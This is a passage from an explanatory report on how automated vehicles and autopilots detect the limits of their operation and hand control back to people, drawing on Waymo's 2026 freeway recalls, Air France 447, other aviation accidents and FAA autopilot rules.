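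Weather is harder to check because a forecast covers a wide area and the hazard may be a single flooded underpass. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. This narrowed the ODD so that the cars would encounter fewer floods while the company worked on how they should respond to one. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had the change by 20 April 2026.

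### Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Many driving systems use machine learning to interpret camera images. A learned model finds patterns in a large set of training examples, and it can give a confident but wrong answer when an input is unlike any of those examples. An out-of-distribution monitor is designed to detect such inputs.

Some monitors use the model's own confidence in its answer, which is cheap to compute but unreliable for the reason just given. Others train several models and check whether they disagree. A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. In one common version, the model reduces each image to a list of numbers, x, and the monitor compares it with the average list, μ:

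distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. With only one number, the formula gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. If that number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 has a distance of 4. The designer sets a distance above which the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar.

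In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) improved a monitor that uses a model's confidence to detect unfamiliar pictures. They trained a model on small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then showed it pictures from a different collection. They set both monitors to accept 95% of the familiar pictures. At that setting, the existing monitor accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, while theirs accepted 4.3%.

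This was a large improvement, but a monitor with this setting still rejects 5% of familiar pictures. With a camera that takes 10 pictures per second, it would raise a false alarm every 2 seconds on average. Requiring five rejections in a row would cut the false alarm rate to about 1 in 3 million (0.05⁵) if the errors were independent. But consecutive pictures of a road are nearly identical, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one is likely to reject the next.

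Monitors are also less accurate when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested this with two similar collections of small pictures. It measured the chance that a monitor would rate a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Using a model trained beforehand on a much larger collection raised that chance from 85% to more than 96%. Both studies used standard image collections, so their figures don't show how often a monitor would be right on a real road.

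An unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign that the model has made a mistake. The monitor may flag a lorry with unusual paintwork that the car can easily avoid, and it may not flag a picture of an ordinary motorway at night in which the model has missed a stopped car.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing requirements for machine-learning systems in aircraft. In a 2024 concept paper, it asks manufacturers to monitor whether each input value stays within its intended range and whether the inputs as a whole fit the intended distribution. Checking ranges alone can miss unusual combinations. For example, a camera-based landing system might have been trained on low sun and on wet runways but never on both together, when the glare is much worse.

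In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is a step towards detailed certification guidance but is not binding.

### Runtime assurance

It is very difficult to prove that a complicated controller, especially a learned one, will behave safely in every situation. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof by using a simple monitor to check the aircraft or car while the complex controller is running. If the vehicle gets too close to a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller. Engineers can then concentrate their most rigorous checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement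 for aircraft.

The monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a complex controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the backup can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The distance needed to stop is:

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the monitor checks the distance ten times per second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks. If the sensor can overstate distances by 5%, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance falls to about 55 metres. These margins add safety, but they make the monitor interrupt the main controller in some situations the controller would have handled.

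If the backup is a driver who needs 10 seconds to take over and then brakes just as hard, the distance rises to 240 metres. That is four times the detection range that UN Regulation 157 requires for speeds up to 80 km/h, so the car needs an automatic backup as well.

A monitor without errors can still fail because of its inputs, as investigators believe happened to the thrust monitor on Sriwijaya Air flight 182. If a car's sensors miss a stopped vehicle, the distance to it never enters the calculation. Giving the monitor separate sensors makes this problem less likely, but the added equipment can also fail or raise false alarms.

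### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that a car leaves its ODD unexpectedly once per 1,000 km, and that its monitor detects 99% of these exits. The monitor also raises five false alarms per 1,000 km. The share of alerts that are true is:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 5) = 0.165

Only about one alert in six is true. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year with the system would receive about 15 true alerts and 75 false ones. A perfect detection rate would barely change the share, because the false alarms would still outnumber the exits by five to one. The designer has to reduce the false alarms, usually at some cost in detection. The table compares this example with two others, also invented:

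| Monitor | False alarms per 1,000 km | Share of alerts that are true | Missed exits per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exit per 1,000 km, 99% detected | 5 | 17% | 1 |
| One exit per 1,000 km, 95% detected | 1 | 49% | 5 |
| One exit per 10,000 km, 99% detected | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |

With the less sensitive monitor, about half the alerts are true, but the car misses five times as many exits. A car driven 15,000 km a year would miss an exit roughly every 16 months instead of every 7 years, and 100,000 such cars would miss 75,000 exits a year instead of 15,000. Which monitor is safer depends on how dangerous a missed exit is and how much false alarms weaken drivers' responses to true ones.

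In the last row, the driving system has improved and exits are ten times rarer. If the monitor stays the same, only about one alert in 51 is true. A driver could then go for months without a true alert while still receiving a false one every 200 km.

Waiting for confirmation also reduces false alarms, but it uses up time. At 130 km/h, a car that waits 2 seconds to confirm an alert travels another 72 metres.

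### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, with no driver to notice a limit the car has missed. In 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo described the first group of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars were alerted to closures and responded to them.

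On 18 May, seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would not fix the second problem, because the car would still enter the closed lane to avoid a hazard it rated as worse.

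The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a position check with up-to-date closure data could have kept the cars away even if they couldn't read the signs. In the Bay Area, the freeway was open and the cars entered the closed section from an adjacent lane, so they needed to know which lanes were closed or to interpret the cones correctly.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. In the report it filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new operating procedures but gave little detail. According to the amended report of 2 July, the new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its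 operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance, which a later section covers.

Slowing down when the car might be in a construction zone is useful because it doesn't require certainty. A false alarm delays the trip slightly or, at worst, makes the slow car obstruct traffic, while a missed construction zone can put workers in the path of a car at full speed. The designer can therefore set a lower threshold for slowing down than for stopping or leaving the freeway.

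Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the software by 29 June. Rides for the public returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, as Wilkins (2026) also described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

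The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Walford (2026) reports in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic behind them, a moving roadblock that no map would have shown in advance. A patrol car moved to block the robotaxi, which then changed lanes and slowed down.

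The ban took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the company had already taken corrective action after the May incidents. The DMV will keep the ban in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

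On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. It reported no collisions or injuries related to the closed lanes. A second recall that day covered intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) linked it to a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the software update for the second recall by 6 November.

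The incidents were rare compared with the number of construction zones the cars pass, which Waymo put at more than 10,000 a day in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. At that rate, the cars would have passed about 400,000 zones between 1 October and 9 November, or about 36,000 for every incident. But Waymo's figure includes city streets, so the incident rate on freeways was probably much higher. On more than one day, three cars entered closed lanes, which suggests that the errors were not independent. Cars running the same software can all misread the same closure, much as the two frozen vanes on flight 888T gave the same wrong angle.

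By 30 November, Waymo had not finished a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem. For now, it keeps the cars off freeways, which requires only checking their position.

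## Choosing whether to stay engaged, do less or let go

A system that detects a limit can alert the person and carry on, take protective action and carry on, give up part of its function, or disengage. Disengaging is the easiest to design, but it gives a person control when the vehicle may be unusually hard to handle. The other three responses work only if the system still has enough authority and good enough data for the tasks it keeps.

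### Protecting an aircraft's speed

Paragraph (h) of the US airliner rule in the eCFR requires a way to keep the aircraft acceptably close to its normal speed range while the flight guidance system is in use. If the speed leaves that range anyway, something must prevent the system from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed. The FAA explains in its circular that it is not enough for the crew to watch the airspeed display, and that ordinary stall and overspeed warnings may come too late. Some autopilots stay engaged until the aircraft slows to a stall.

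Paragraph 57 of the circular accepts several designs. They differ most clearly on an approach where the engines produce too little thrust to hold both the glide path and the speed:

| Response | What the autopilot does | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and protect | Leaves the glide path to hold a minimum speed | Add thrust and return to the path, or abandon the approach |
| Alert and stay engaged | Stays on the glide path as the speed falls | Add thrust or abandon the approach before the aircraft gets too slow |
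| Alert and disengage | Stays on the path down to the minimum speed, then disengages | Add thrust and fly by hand back to the path, or abandon the approach |

A manufacturer can also leave the protection to another system, such as the flight control computers. In every row of the table, the pilot still has to add thrust, because an autopilot that moves only the control surfaces must lose height to gain speed. The FAA therefore suggests that designers consider engaging the autothrust automatically when speed protection starts.

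If the autopilot stays engaged without protecting the speed, safety depends on a low-speed alert. The FAA has accepted an alert at about 1.13 times the reference stall speed with landing flaps, or about 124 knots for an aircraft with a reference stall speed of 110 knots. If that aircraft is losing 1 knot per second, the crew has 14 seconds after the alert before it slows to 110 knots. At 2 knots per second, they have 7. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the autopilot stayed engaged and held the glide path while the speed fell.

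Protective action can create another hazard. An aircraft flying too fast in level flight could slow down by climbing, but it would then leave its assigned altitude and might come close to other traffic. The FAA prefers the autopilot to hold altitude while the excess is small, for example up to 6 knots above the maximum operating speed, so that the autothrust or the pilot can reduce thrust. Beyond that margin, the autopilot may climb. This design combines two of the responses, alerting first and protecting later.

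### How an engaged autopilot can hide a problem

Although an autopilot can help the crew in difficult conditions, the FAA tells manufacturers to address the risk that it will "mask a condition from the flightcrew" or delay their response.

An autopilot can mask a growing problem by controlling the aircraft well. A pilot flying by hand would feel the increasing effort needed to hold the flight path, but a pilot watching the instruments sees only that the path is being held. If thrust is too low in level flight, the autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude, so the altimeter reading stays steady while the aircraft slows down.

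If the autopilot disengages early, it no longer masks the problem, but it also no longer helps the crew fly the aircraft. The alternative is to keep it engaged, show the crew how much of its control authority it is using, and alert them before it reaches its limit. Without that information, the crew may first learn of the problem when the autopilot disengages, as happened in the icing accidents covered in the next section.

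### Air France flight 447

On Air France flight 447, the automation disengaged because it had lost reliable airspeed data. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet in the early hours of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the disengagement, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, described what followed in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

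The A330 measures airspeed with three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers compare that pressure with the static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air, to calculate the speed. Electric heaters keep the probes free of ice, but when the air holds a very high concentration of ice crystals, they can enter a tube faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops towards the static pressure, and the indicated speed falls sharply. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

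When this happened to flight 447, different parts of the automation responded in different ways:

- The autopilot disengaged, and only the crew could re-engage it.
- The autothrust disengaged a few seconds later, but the thrust stayed locked at its last value until the crew moved the levers.
- The flight directors' steering cues disappeared, then came back by themselves whenever enough speed readings agreed.
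- The flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law".

A control law is the set of rules that the flight control computers use to turn sidestick movements into control surface movements. In normal law, the computers limit pitch, bank and angle of attack, so the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. In the version of alternate law that flight 447 entered, the aircraft could stall. The sidestick handled much as before in pitch, but in roll it now moved the control surfaces directly, so the pilot flying had to adapt to a new roll response.

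The aircraft was out of control within about a minute:

| Time after the autopilot disengaged | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes control; the aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right within two seconds |
| 5–8 s | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly, after he pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before |
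| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues; the pilot flying selects full thrust but keeps making nose-up inputs |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree at 185 knots; the aircraft is near its peak of about 38,000 feet |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

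The climb slowed the aircraft. At 35,000 feet in standard air, Mach 0.8 is a true airspeed of 461 knots. If thrust balanced drag, climbing 3,000 feet would by itself reduce that to about 380 knots. Flight 447 had less thrust than that. The autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly for turbulence, so the thrust locked at 84% of the engines' reference fan speed, when level flight needed 95%. The pilot flying adjusted it after 18 seconds, and by then the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute.

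The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. After the continuous stall warning began, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and left it there. The angle of attack later exceeded 40 degrees.

Surprise may explain the pilot's first abrupt pull on the stick, but the BEA found it harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the roll, afraid of flying too fast, or following the flight director. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning.

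### What the computers could detect

The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speed readings. They also change to alternate law if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. A real drop that fast would require a deceleration of about 1.6 g, so outside a violent gust the measurement is almost certainly wrong. Airbus intended this check to detect the blockage of several probes, and it did so on flight 447.

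The crew saw messages listing the consequences of the unreliable speed readings, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, but no message that the readings themselves were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and the BEA thought this could make a crew worry about flying too fast.

The computers had no way of knowing the true speed from the blocked probes, or how long the blockage would last. Two other functions relied on the faulty data:

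The flight directors returned when two airspeed readings agreed, but in a mode that followed a vertical speed instead of the cruising altitude. The target was at one point a climb of 6,000 feet per minute and later one of 1,400. Some of the cues called for nose-up inputs when the aircraft needed to descend. The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the cues, and questioned whether the flight directors should return automatically at all.

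The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning depends on the Mach number. When all three Mach readings collapsed, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which probably cut the first warnings short. Later, in the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still stalled. The computers do this to prevent false warnings when there is too little airflow to move the vanes. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, so a correct action seemed to bring the danger back. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling up.

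A warning that stops as the stall deepens is worse than one that fails altogether, because the silence can make the wrong action seem to work. But the BEA thought it was probably too late to save the aircraft by the time this happened.

### Crews who kept control

The BEA reviewed 13 earlier events in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The automation behaved much as it did on flight 447:

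| | 13 earlier events | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disengaged | 13 | Yes |
| Change to alternate law | 13, one of them temporary | Yes |
| Autothrust disengaged by itself | 10 | Yes |
| Stall warning | 9 | Yes |
| Signs that the crew applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure | None | No |
| Change in altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents | Climb of about 3,000 feet, then a stall |

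These crews generally held their cruise attitude or descended, and all of them got the autopilot and autothrust back. Four of the crews did not correctly identify the problem. The comparison shows that losing the automation did not make a crash inevitable, even for crews who did not follow the procedure.

Thirteen safe outcomes do not show that the handback was safe. Even if one such event in five ended in a crash, there would be about a 5% chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row. The events were also not a random sample, because the BEA could study only those with crew reports and recorded data. Conditions varied, and the recordings often lacked some of the speeds or angles of attack.

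A fourteenth case, which the BEA left out of its 13 because there was no crew report, came closer to disaster. When an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM lost its airspeed readings in November 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up, to as much as 13 degrees. They answered the stall warnings with strong nose-down inputs and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude, though the forces on the aircraft ranged from 1.96 g to −0.26 g. The pilots of flight 447 also pulled the nose up at first, but they responded to the stall warnings with more nose-up inputs.

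Before the accident, the good outcomes of earlier incidents had been reassuring. Airbus classed a sudden loss of several speed readings as "major" partly because crews were trained in a procedure for it. According to the BEA, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control as long as aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. They did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. In March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA decided not to make new probes mandatory for the A330 and A340.

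### Should the autopilot have held pitch and thrust?

An autopilot can hold an attitude without airspeed, because pitch and bank come from inertial sensors, which ice in a pitot probe cannot affect. Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots switch off the automation and set pitch and thrust from a table, and a computer could follow the same table. On flight 447, each pilot's speed display was wrong for about a minute at most.

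A BEA simulation supports this argument. The simulation, which ran until 49 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, showed that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. An autopilot that only kept the wings level could have prevented the roll.

A pitch-and-thrust hold would ignore airspeed, whereas the problems in the earlier events involved automation that still used it. Those events give some support to the usual reply that a system without valid airspeed should not fly the aircraft. In two events, the autothrust stayed engaged and the engines' fan speed swung between 48% and 100%. In two others, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that an autopilot using false low speeds could move the controls in ways unsuited to the real speed.

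The hold can't simply keep the last values, because flight 447 would then have stayed at 84% fan speed and slowed down. The BEA noted that in alternate law, an aircraft with too little thrust can eventually stall even if nobody moves the sidestick. The computer would instead have to look up a suitable pitch and thrust for the aircraft's weight and altitude.

Turbulence is another problem, because holding the pitch constant does not keep the angle of attack constant. At 461 knots, air rising at 5 metres per second adds about 1.2 degrees to the angle of attack, and the margin to the stall warning in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees. Such a gust may pass quickly, but the pitch hold would need some protection based on angle of attack. The aircraft's logic would have to keep using the angle-of-attack vanes when the measured airspeed collapsed. The hold would also have to last longer than flight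 447 would have needed, because in one earlier event the recorded speed was continuously invalid for 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

A pitch-and-thrust hold, with a clear message about the airspeed, would probably have carried flight 447 through its minute of false readings, but the evidence does not show that a hold would be safe in every loss of airspeed. Even without one, Airbus could have told the crew what the computers had detected and kept the flight directors off until the crew selected them again.

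### Backup airspeed

An aircraft can also estimate its speed without pitot probes. In steady flight, the lift depends on speed and angle of attack, so a computer that knows the weight can work out the speed:

V = √[2nW ÷ (ρSC)]

W is the aircraft's weight, n the load factor (1 in level flight), S the wing area and ρ the density of the air. C is the lift coefficient, which the computer gets from the angle of attack and the flap setting. At high altitude, the calculation must also account for the effect of Mach number on C.

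Airbus's Backup Speed Scale and the synthetic airspeed on the Boeing 787 both use angle of attack. The Airbus scale shows the pilot coloured bands for safe and unsafe speeds after the crew has switched off the normal air data. It helps a pilot fly by hand, but does not by itself keep an autopilot engaged. The A330 autopilot described by the BEA needs at least two valid air data sources. An autopilot can stay engaged only if it also receives the backup speed and its designers have shown that the estimate is accurate enough to use.

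Estimating airspeed from angle of attack is least accurate in cruise. According to the BEA, a change of 1 degree in angle of attack corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise, but only 5 knots during take-off or approach. An error of half a degree would therefore put the estimate out by about 12 knots in cruise and less than 3 on approach. The vanes that measure the angle can also freeze, as they did on XL Airways flight 888T.

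Ground speed from satellite or inertial systems offers an independent check on airspeed. Suppose an aircraft has a true airspeed of 461 knots and a 30-knot headwind, so its ground speed is 431 knots. If the probes ice up, the computer can add the last known headwind to the ground speed and still get 461. The estimate becomes less reliable as the wind changes, but it can expose a large error. In a BEA example, a blocked probe makes the same aircraft appear to have a true airspeed of 182 knots and a tailwind of 249 knots, but the wind could not change that much in a few seconds.

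### Doing less in a car

Unlike an aircraft in cruise, a car can slow down a great deal without falling. Slowing reduces the braking distance and gives both the system and the driver more time. UN Regulation 157 already requires Level 3 systems to adapt their maximum speed to the conditions. In the San Antonio crash, slowing from 75 to 65 mph would have shortened the Ford's braking distance by about a quarter and brought it back to a speed at which its cruise control could respond to stationary vehicles. The system might still have failed to recognise the stopped Honda in the dark. Slowing down on a fast road also increases the risk of being hit from behind.

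A hands-free system can instead require the driver to hold the wheel. The car goes on doing the same work, but the driver can take over sooner. UNECE expects Level 2 systems to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, to warn an inattentive driver, and eventually to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, so a driver who is holding the wheel may still respond slowly.

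A system can also give up steering and keep controlling the speed. UNECE notes that this temporarily reduces a Level 2 system to Level 1. Doing this makes sense if the camera loses the lane markings while the radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead. But the driver has to notice at once. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. At 100 km/h, if it points 1 degree away from the lane's direction, it will reach the line in about 1.7 seconds.

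Because the cruise control is still working, the car may feel as if nothing has changed. Dropping both functions would make the change easier to notice, but the car would no longer brake automatically for traffic ahead. The A330's designers faced a similar choice when they kept some protections in alternate law. The cockpit displayed "PROT LOST" for every version of that law, so the crew had to work out which protections remained.

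## Warning before release and limiting the disturbance

When an autopilot holds the wings level against uneven ice or thrust, the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot disengages, its servo releases the controls, which move back towards neutral and no longer counteract the ice or thrust. The aircraft then rolls as though someone had suddenly applied the opposite control.

How fast it rolls depends on how much authority the autopilot was using. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that full authority could roll the aircraft at 15 degrees per second. An autopilot using 80% of that against ice is holding back a roll of about 12 degrees per second. In cruise, where the FAA assumes that a pilot needs at least 4 seconds to recognise a problem and react, the bank could reach 48 degrees before the recovery begins:

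| Authority in use at release | Roll rate after release | Bank after 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3° per second | 12° |
| 50% | 7.5° per second | 30° |
| 80% | 12° per second | 48° |
| 100% | 15° per second | 60° |

The real angles would be a little smaller, because a roll takes a moment to build. But ice can make the recovery harder. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an interim policy issued in February 2001, describes ice gradually reducing control until the autopilot runs out of authority and disengages. The pilot then has to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and handling much worse than usual.

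The same thing can happen in pitch. If the automatic trim stops working, the servo has to hold the elevator against a steady load, and the nose rises or drops when the servo disengages.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its right outer engine lost power. The uneven thrust turned the nose to the right, which made the aircraft roll right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot could move only the ailerons and spoilers, and only as far as turning the control wheel about 23 degrees would move them.

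The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructed the next two minutes from the flight recorder:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Wings level, rolling slowly right |
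| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then returning to centre | 64° right |

For more than a minute, the wings stayed almost level while the autopilot used up its authority. The aircraft was also slowing down, so the ailerons countered less and less of the roll at the same wheel angle. The upset therefore began before the autopilot disengaged. Disengaging it removed the left-roll control that was still slowing the roll.

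The captain disengaged the autopilot by hand because he wanted to lower the nose faster and stop the loss of speed. He and the flight engineer had been trying to restart the engine, and he had not used the rudder. The aircraft then entered cloud, and the crew thought their attitude indicators had failed. The recorder shows the wheel turning as far as 59 degrees to the right, in the direction the aircraft was already rolling.

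The 747 rolled through a full circle and pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down. Forces of up to about 5 g tore off large parts of the tailplane. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, with overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. In Boeing's training manual, the procedure for an engine failure with the autopilot engaged was to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disengage the autopilot. This moves the load from the autopilot to the rudder, so disengaging disturbs the aircraft little. The deflected wheel was also a visible sign of the problem, but nothing drew the crew's attention to it.

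### Roselawn and Monroe

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72, was holding at 10,000 feet near Roselawn, Indiana, in cloud containing unusually large drops of freezing water. The NTSB found that a ridge of ice had formed on the wing behind the inflatable boots that break ice off its leading edge. When the crew retracted the flaps during a descent, the wing met the air at a steeper angle. The airflow behind the ridge then began to pull the ailerons towards a right roll. The ATR had no hydraulic power to hold its ailerons against this force.

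About half a second after the ailerons began to move, they swung almost to full deflection and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right, started to recover, then rolled right again past inverted. All 68 people on board died.

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was slowing in a left turn at 4,000 feet near Monroe, Michigan. Thin, rough ice on the wings had made the aircraft likely to stall at a higher speed than normal. As the left bank steepened, the autopilot applied right-roll control to oppose it. The autopilot disengaged at about 45 degrees of bank, and roughly two seconds later the bank had reached about 140 degrees. All 29 people on board died.

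An alert for a steadily growing command could have helped the crew of flight 006, and perhaps the Comair crew. At Roselawn, it would have had about half a second to work, so the crew's best protection would have been to recognise the icing conditions and leave them before the ailerons moved.

### From the accidents to the 2006 rule

The FAA's guidance on approving autopilots dated from 1968. The FAA later explained that it had certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload but left the crew responsible for the flight path. The guidance dealt mainly with autopilot failures, and the FAA expected at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. It accepted that pilots would notice trouble through their training, a failure alert, or the aircraft's motion and sound. But on flights 006, 4184 and 3272 the autopilot had not failed, and a working autopilot can mask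 those signs.

Slow failures had raised similar doubts. In 1991, the NTSB began investigating an upset in which an airliner had rolled into a steep bank without its crew noticing, lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound. An autopilot fault could produce a roll too slow to feel. The NTSB's recommendation A-92-035 asked the FAA for guidance on such faults. (The preamble to the FAA's 2006 rule links this recommendation to a crash at Nagoya, Japan, but that crash happened in 1994.)

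According to the FAA's 2004 proposal, the agency set up a Human Factors Team mainly because of the Nagoya crash, described below. The team included representatives of NASA and the European regulators, with advisers from three universities. In its June 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, the team found that pilots were often surprised by the automation and commonly asked, "What is it doing now?" It also identified interactions between pilots and autopilots that left aircraft dangerously out of trim.

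In August 1997, the FAA asked an advisory committee to propose new requirements within 18 months, but the committee's working group took until 2002. The group's report, in the FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (1997), lists 11 accidents and incidents that the proposed rule and guidance might have prevented or made less serious, including flight 006, Roselawn, Comair 3272 and Nagoya. The group called this assessment "very subjective" and said it could not be certain that the proposals would have prevented any of them.

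The FAA published its proposal in August 2004 and the final rule in April 2006, 12 years after the Nagoya crash. The agency calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years.

The rule has limited effect on older aircraft. The FAA explained in 2004 that replacing an old analogue autopilot with a digital one is not by itself a significant change, so the manufacturer may use an earlier version of the rule. Even for a significant change, the manufacturer can be excused from requirements it shows to be impractical.

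### How large a disturbance the rule allows

The rule in the eCFR limits the size of a transient according to what the system is doing and the class of flight condition:

| Paragraph | Event | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | The system engages, or switches a mode or sensor | Minor |
| (d) | An automatic control function disengages in normal conditions | Minor |
| (e) | An automatic control function disengages in rare normal or non-normal conditions | Significant |

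Paragraph (n) defines both grades of transient. A minor one does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can easily deal with it. It may slightly increase their workload or cause some physical discomfort in the cabin.

A significant transient may reduce safety margins significantly and cause physical distress, possibly including non-fatal injuries. The crew must still be able to keep the aircraft within its normal flight envelope, or return it there, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The rule also limits the force the pilot may need to apply and excludes accelerations or attitudes that might further endanger the people on board.

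The working group's draft had no separate grade for minor transients. It banned significant transients in normal conditions, and in other conditions it required only that recovery not take exceptional skill or strength. The FAA added the minor grade to distinguish the two limits clearly, and put the definitions in the rule itself so that manufacturers would not have to look elsewhere.

Transport Canada objected to including injuries in the definition because it considered the term too open to interpretation. It wanted certification specialists to decide whether a transient was acceptable. The FAA wanted the result to depend less on the judgement of individual specialists, and kept the wording because it matched the agency's existing classification of failures. A minor transient corresponds to a minor failure and a significant one to a major failure.

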